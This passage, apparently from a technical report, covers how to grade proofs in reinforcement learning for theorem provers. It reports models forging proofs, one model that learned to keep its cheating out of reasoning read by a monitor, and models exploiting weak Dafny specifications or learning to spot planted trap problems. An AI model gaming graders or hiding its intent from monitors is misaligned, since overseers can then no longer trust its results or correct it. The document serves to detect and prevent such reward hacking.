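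A reward of 0 teaches the model to treat a detected forgery as an ordinary failure. With a reward of −1, a single detected forgery among 15 ordinary failures gets an advantage of −3.9, which discourages forging. If the grader catches more than half of all forgeries, a reward of −1 also makes forging worse on average than failing honestly.

A penalty for detected forgeries may teach the model to avoid detection. Take a group with one detected forgery, one undetected forgery and 14 failures. If detected forgeries earn 0, the undetected one has an advantage of +3.9 and the detected one −0.26. If they earn −1, the advantages are +2.8 and −2.8. The undetected forgery has the higher advantage under both rules, but the penalty widens the gap from 4.1 to 5.7.

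Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that showed this kind of concealment. A model first cheated openly on coding tasks. Under stronger optimisation, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still cheating often. The penalty depended on a monitor that read the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by changing what it wrote. A statement comparison or an axiom audit is harder to evade because its result depends on what the file proves, regardless of how the model describes it.

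There seems to be no published comparison of zero and negative rewards for forged proofs. Zero is the better default, since a negative reward would also punish honest proofs that break a technical rule, for example by using a forbidden but harmless command. Operators can also monitor the model's reasoning for new loopholes, as long as the findings don't affect the reward.

### Timeouts and crashes

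Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a 60-second limit for checking theorem statements. A timeout doesn't show that a proof is wrong, so counting it as a failure will reject some valid proofs.

The available evidence favours accepting that loss. Gupta and Joshi report code-generation experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards. They measured a grader's quality as J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. At J = 0.3, training reached a score of 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a correct grader.

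Some developers leave unfinished attempts out of the update instead of scoring them 0. Gupta and Joshi note that this helps when the limit on the length of a model's answer is short, but not when it is long. Leaving out proofs that time out in the checker would create a bad incentive. In a group with some successes, an ordinary failure has a negative advantage and an excluded attempt has none, so the model would do better by writing a proof that times out than one that the checker rejects.

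The grader should make an exception for failures caused by its own equipment. If a check crashes, the grader can repeat it on another machine and count a second crash as a failure. If a whole server goes down, the grader should discard the affected groups. Limiting processor time instead of elapsed time also keeps proofs from failing merely because the machine was busy.

### False statements as alarms

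*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) proposed adding known false statements to the training problems. If the grader accepts a proof of one, the checking process has a flaw. The method is untested, though Rute recalled in the same discussion that a competition for automated provers begins with a similar soundness check.

If 1% of a million samples are attempts to prove false statements, and one such attempt in 10,000 is a forgery, the operator can expect one alarm on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Raising the share to 5% raises that chance to over 99%, but uses 50,000 attempts on statements that have no valid proof.

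The forgery rate could be higher on false statements than on average, since in the CAPRI experiment the model broke the rules mostly on problems it couldn't solve. But Rute expected a lower rate on obvious falsehoods, because a language model may not seriously try to prove them. The planted statements should therefore look like ordinary problems. One way to write them is to remove a necessary hypothesis from a real theorem and confirm with a counterexample that the result is false.

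GasStationManager also suggested a variant that gives the model both a statement and its negation. If the checks accept proofs of both, something is wrong, and nobody needs to know in advance which is true to detect this.

Another worry in that discussion is that if developers discard every model that sets off the alarm, they may end up with one that recognises the traps and cheats elsewhere. Giving a negative reward for proving a planted statement would make this more likely, because it would train the model to tell planted statements from real ones. If every attempt at a planted statement gets a reward of 0, that group of attempts produces no update. When the alarm goes off, the operator should stop the run and find the loophole.

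### Reading accepted proofs

Planted statements reveal only the forgeries that a model tries on them, so people should also read some of the proofs that earned a reward. An unusually short proof of a hard theorem is worth reviewing, although it may just use a good library lemma. Other useful signs are a first success after hundreds of failures and a proof that still works after deleting one of the theorem's hypotheses. The hypothesis test would have flagged DeepSeek's published proof about matrices, which never used orthogonality. No experiment has established how well these signs work. People should use them to choose proofs for review, not to change the reward.

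Sudden progress deserves the same attention. LongCat's developers found the cheating because the pass rate shot up around step 80. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the share of rewarded programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Closer analysis showed that the models were exploiting specifications too weak to require the intended program. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let models revise their attempts, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The acceptance procedure in the table would not have caught this exploitation, because the programs did meet their specifications.

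Language models can help choose what people read. GasStationManager showed DeepSeek's `apply?` proof from miniF2F to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both flagged the `apply?` line. But both also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its chained tactics. Newer models are probably better at this, but using one as part of the reward would give the model being trained something else to exploit. In a training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the answers became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the language model used as judge tended to approve it.

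### Retesting old rewards after a bug fix

Fixing a bug doesn't correct rewards already given, so the operator should keep every rewarded proof, with the exact task and the versions of all the software, and recheck them all after a fix. In He and colleagues' experiment, more than 99.5% of samples were at most 512 tokens long, and a million samples of that length would take up only about two gigabytes.

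The repeat run needs the same library as the original, or renamed lemmas will make valid proofs fail. In Lean, the operator can store exported proofs and recheck them with a corrected checker without rebuilding the source. Rocq's compiled files work only with the Rocq version that produced them, so the operator has to recompile the source with a corrected Rocq and a compatible library. In Isabelle, the operator normally has to rerun the source too.

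Changing a stored reward from 1 to 0 doesn't undo its effect on the model. The operator has to find the first forgery that earned a reward and restart from a copy of the model saved before that forgery. LongCat's restart came at about the point where the pass rate had surged, and an earlier restart might have left fewer than 203 rejected samples.

Developers also have to remove forgeries from any collection of accepted proofs they use to train later models. *Countdown-Code* shows that even a small share of cheats can teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues collected 15,599 accepted solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats. Several models that had not learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone did learn to when they were trained on this collection first. When the researchers removed the cheats before training, the model they tested kept cheating at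 a rate near zero and solved more problems honestly than under any of their other countermeasures.

Each forgery can also become a permanent test for the grader. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss lists Lean exploits from 2023 to 2025, including a proof of False that `#print axioms` missed. Coq's list of critical bugs and the tricks from the Munich proof contests could supply similar tests for Rocq and Isabelle. A new version of the grader should reject every exploit in the collection before it gives out any rewards.

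### What strict checking costs

The time limit caps the compute needed for building. If each check uses one processor core, building a million samples takes at most about 4,200 core-hours with a 15-second limit and 16,700 with a 60-second limit. The later steps add less because fewer samples reach them. If 5% of the samples need a 30-second recheck, the rechecks add about 420 core-hours, or 10% of the maximum build time at the shorter limit. These figures are illustrative, but they show that whether rechecking is practical depends largely on the acceptance rate. If a model cheated as LongCat's did, with 98% of its samples compiling, almost every sample would go on to the later checks.

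Loading a library can take longer than checking a short proof. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes a pool of Lean processes that keep Mathlib loaded between checks. The paper still left out part of its data to stay within the computing budget for verification. Reusing processes this way depends on step 1 keeping code out of the submissions.

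Rocq and Isabelle graders would need different ways to save time. In Rocq, the `-admit` option of `rocqchk` avoids rechecking the libraries. In Isabelle, a live session can first reject the many proofs that fail, and one batch build can then check the rest together as separate theories. If the batch fails, the grader can split it to find the bad proof. This Isabelle method is a proposal, and it depends on keeping ML code out of the submissions. Most published training set-ups use Lean, so an operator would have to measure how much time these methods save.

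Rute proposed using a fast check during training, with a strict check run occasionally to find faults in the fast one. The strict check would also be run on every final result. Checking a random tenth of the rewarded proofs would find about 10 of the 100 forgeries in the earlier example, which is enough to alert the operator. It wouldn't remove the incentive to forge proofs, because nine forgeries in ten would still earn the full reward. If the operator can't recheck every accepted proof, it should start with groups that have only one or two successes, where a forgery would have the greatest effect.
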